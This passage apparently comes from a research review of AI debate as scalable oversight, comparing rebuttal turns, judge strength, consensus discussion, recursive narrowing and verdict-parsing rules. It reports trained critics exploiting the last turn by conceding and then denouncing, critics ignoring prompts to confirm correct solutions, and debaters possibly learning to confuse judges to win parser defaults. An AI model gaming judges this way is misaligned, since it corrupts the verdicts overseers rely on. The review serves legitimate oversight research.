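Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a smaller training project in which Qwen3-30B debated competition mathematics. The model already solved most of these problems, so the project limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text) to leave room for improvement. One version of the training used a solution and a critique, and another added a rebuttal and a final reply from the critic. With the weaker of two judges, Llama 3.1 8B, both versions improved the solutions more than training without a critic did.

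In the four-turn version, however, the critic learned to exploit the extra turns by first agreeing that the solution was correct, then denouncing it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Accuracy still rose, perhaps because a better solution improved the proposer's chances even when the judge would probably reject it. These results come from a single random seed, so another run might differ.

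This project and ABA both add turns, but Alice speaks last in ABA and the critic speaks last in the four-turn version. Comparing them only by length would leave out this difference.

### Why do the results differ?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic is free to agree with the solution, and its mistakes are mostly failures to spot errors, so the rebuttals have few false criticisms to correct. Arcadia Alignment's prompts forbid the critic to concede, so it has to attack correct solutions too. Kenton and colleagues reward the critic, Bob, for every vote against Alice, and Bob stops conceding as training goes on, even when the prompt tells him to confirm correct solutions.

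The judge's ability to check the arguments matters as well.

| Experiment | Critic | Judge | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Free to agree | Weaker model | No measurable difference |
| Arcadia Alignment, programming and puzzles | Must attack | Weaker model, one-word verdict | More correct solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment, Lean proofs | Must attack | Weaker model, one-word verdict | Fewer correct solutions |
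| Kenton and colleagues, standard judge | Rewarded for attacking | Reasons step by step | No advantage |
| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge | Rewarded for attacking | No reasoning, fewer than 50 words | Better judgments and more correct solutions |

These results suggest that a rebuttal helps most when the critic makes false accusations that the judge can't easily dismiss alone but can recognize as false once someone explains the mistake. The Lean results may show that when the judge can't check the rebuttal either, a confident defense makes wrong proofs more convincing.

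However, a judge's ability to reason doesn't always make the extra turns unnecessary. Arcadia Alignment let the judge reason before ruling on the programming questions, which improved accuracy when there was no debate but otherwise changed little.

"Weak judge" also means different things in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues used a fairly capable model but stopped it from reasoning at length, whereas Qwen3-4B is a small model that often relied on the critic's opinion. An extra speech may help a capable judge that can't reason at length, but not one that can't follow the subject.

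In an evaluation, a rebuttal matters only if it changes the verdict, but in training, debaters can also change what they write because they expect a reply. Alice might give a clearer solution because Bob will look for gaps, and Bob might avoid a false accusation that Alice could easily expose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes no claim about this benefit because its experiments involve no training.

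No experiment has tested these explanations together by varying the critic's incentives, the judge's ability and the number of turns on the same questions.

### Discussions that aim for agreement

Many papers also use "debate" for a discussion in which several models try to agree on an answer. More rounds give the models more chances to correct mistakes, but also to copy one another. The models don't have to persuade a judge, so results from these discussions are poor evidence about how long an adversarial debate should be.

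The benefit of extra rounds usually shrinks quickly. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 difficult science questions, and most of the improvement came by the fourth round. *MADA-RL* (2026) trains pairs of models, one to answer and one to criticize. Two rounds did significantly better than one, and a third added a smaller gain.

Judges can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), about 93% of the drop in disagreement happened in the first round, and 96% of the judges who changed their vote joined the majority. Accuracy barely changed, but every wrong decision became unanimous. When the judges were asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's vote, agreement rose about 80% as much.

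*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen et al., 2026) combines discussion with a form of narrowing. Two models look for the specific premise or step on which they disagree, and either may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or reach a maximum number of turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer. On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which neither side could change its answer.

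In the paper's setup, the models start with two different answers, one of them correct. A judge guessing at random would be right half the time, so the standard debates gave the judge almost no help. Letting the models concede can improve on this because they may settle the question before the judge has to. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and generally reason reliably. The judge would also tend to accept a false answer that both models agreed on. The experiment changes both the debaters' goal and the stopping rule, so it doesn't show how much the narrowing contributed.

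### The trained debate with levels

Kenton and colleagues describe one drawback of leaving out levels. Their judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is correct, but a solution with a flawed step can still end in the right answer. So even if Bob finds a flaw, the judge may have to solve the whole problem. If the debate narrowed to the flawed step, the judge could check only that step.

Guan and Hou trained debaters to narrow the debate, with a prover that breaks an answer into subclaims and an estimator that gives each one a probability. The judge was GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0.

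The debaters started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and later experiments used three- and eight-billion-parameter versions. After every batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the judge's rulings on the subclaims. They updated the prover only after every fifth batch, rewarding it for finding subclaims with inaccurate probabilities and for breakdowns that led to correct answers.

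Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or close to zero. The prover behaved almost the same as the original model. In the short debate that Guan and Hou print, the estimator's probabilities are all close to 50%, even though it could read the passage the question was about.

#### Why it failed

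The breakdowns often had little connection to the claims they were supposed to support. This undermines the procedure, because a correct ruling on an irrelevant subclaim doesn't show whether the original answer is right. It also makes depth harmful, because an irrelevant step becomes more likely with each added level. If each subclaim independently has an 80% chance of being relevant to the claim above it, the chance that every step is relevant is 64% after two levels and about 33% after five.

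The judge's rulings were also noisy, so the prover's rewards and penalties often had little to do with the quality of its argument. This gave the estimator unreliable examples to learn from, and its poor probabilities gave the prover little useful feedback.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what current training methods can teach, rather than just to small models. The mismatch may be real, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations because all the models were small, which they list as a limitation. Debates between models that can't produce relevant subclaims are not a fair test of the theory.

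The experiment also differed from the latest theory. Guan and Hou published their paper on June 23, 2026, before Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their theorem in July. The corrected protocol uses a probability for every combination of answers, while Guan and Hou's estimator could give each subclaim a separate probability. They also trained the estimator on rulings about many subclaims, whereas a recursive debate is supposed to need a ruling only on the last subclaim.

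They recommend starting with subclaims that software can check exactly, such as whether a quotation appears in a passage. They would then collect good breakdowns and train the estimator on them before letting it compete with the prover. They would test deep trees with hidden errors only after this simpler training worked.

*Tree-of-Concerns* compared depths and lost precision at a second level. Because it produces criticisms of papers rather than verdicts, this result doesn't show whether more levels would lead to better verdicts.

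### When software chooses the verdict

An experiment needs a rule for replies that its software can't read. A judge might fail to name a winner or use the wrong format. The program then has to choose a result, discard the case or ask again. This rule can affect the results even if nobody thought of it as part of the debate.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports this problem in its own experiment. Two AI judges compared two answers, A and B, and discussed them for up to three rounds of rebuttals. When the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds.

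Accuracy appeared to rise substantially in some pairings. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B worked with the much stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy was 31.7 percentage points higher at the end than after the first round. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the discussion, because they hadn't saved the judges' original replies or recorded which ones the software had failed to read.

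A longer debate could appear to improve accuracy even if the judge's verdicts don't change. Suppose A is correct half the time and the judge is right in 80% of cases. In the first round, the software can't read 30% of the judge's replies and records A for them, so the recorded accuracy is 71% (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). If the judge gives the same verdicts in the next round but formats them all correctly, the recorded accuracy rises nine points to 80%.

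Discarding unreadable verdicts can also distort a comparison. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, the number of usable cases fell from 600 to 323 after the first round of discussion, then to 300 and 291. One judge produced most of the unreadable verdicts, so the researchers repeated the analysis without it. The remaining judges still moved rapidly toward agreement, so the missing cases probably don't explain the result.

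Guan and Hou found that their scoring mistakenly rewarded unreadable replies. They scored the estimator by the squared difference between its probability and the judge's ruling, so zero was a perfect score. In their test without training, a few debates scored zero because the estimator hadn't given a valid probability, which made its average performance look better than it was.

If an unreadable verdict always counted as a win for A, the debater defending A could learn in training to confuse the judge. Longer debates could make this easier if the extra text caused the judge to run out of space before naming a winner. Yang and colleagues recommend saving every raw reply and intermediate verdict, and reporting how often the software fails to read a reply and what it does when that happens.
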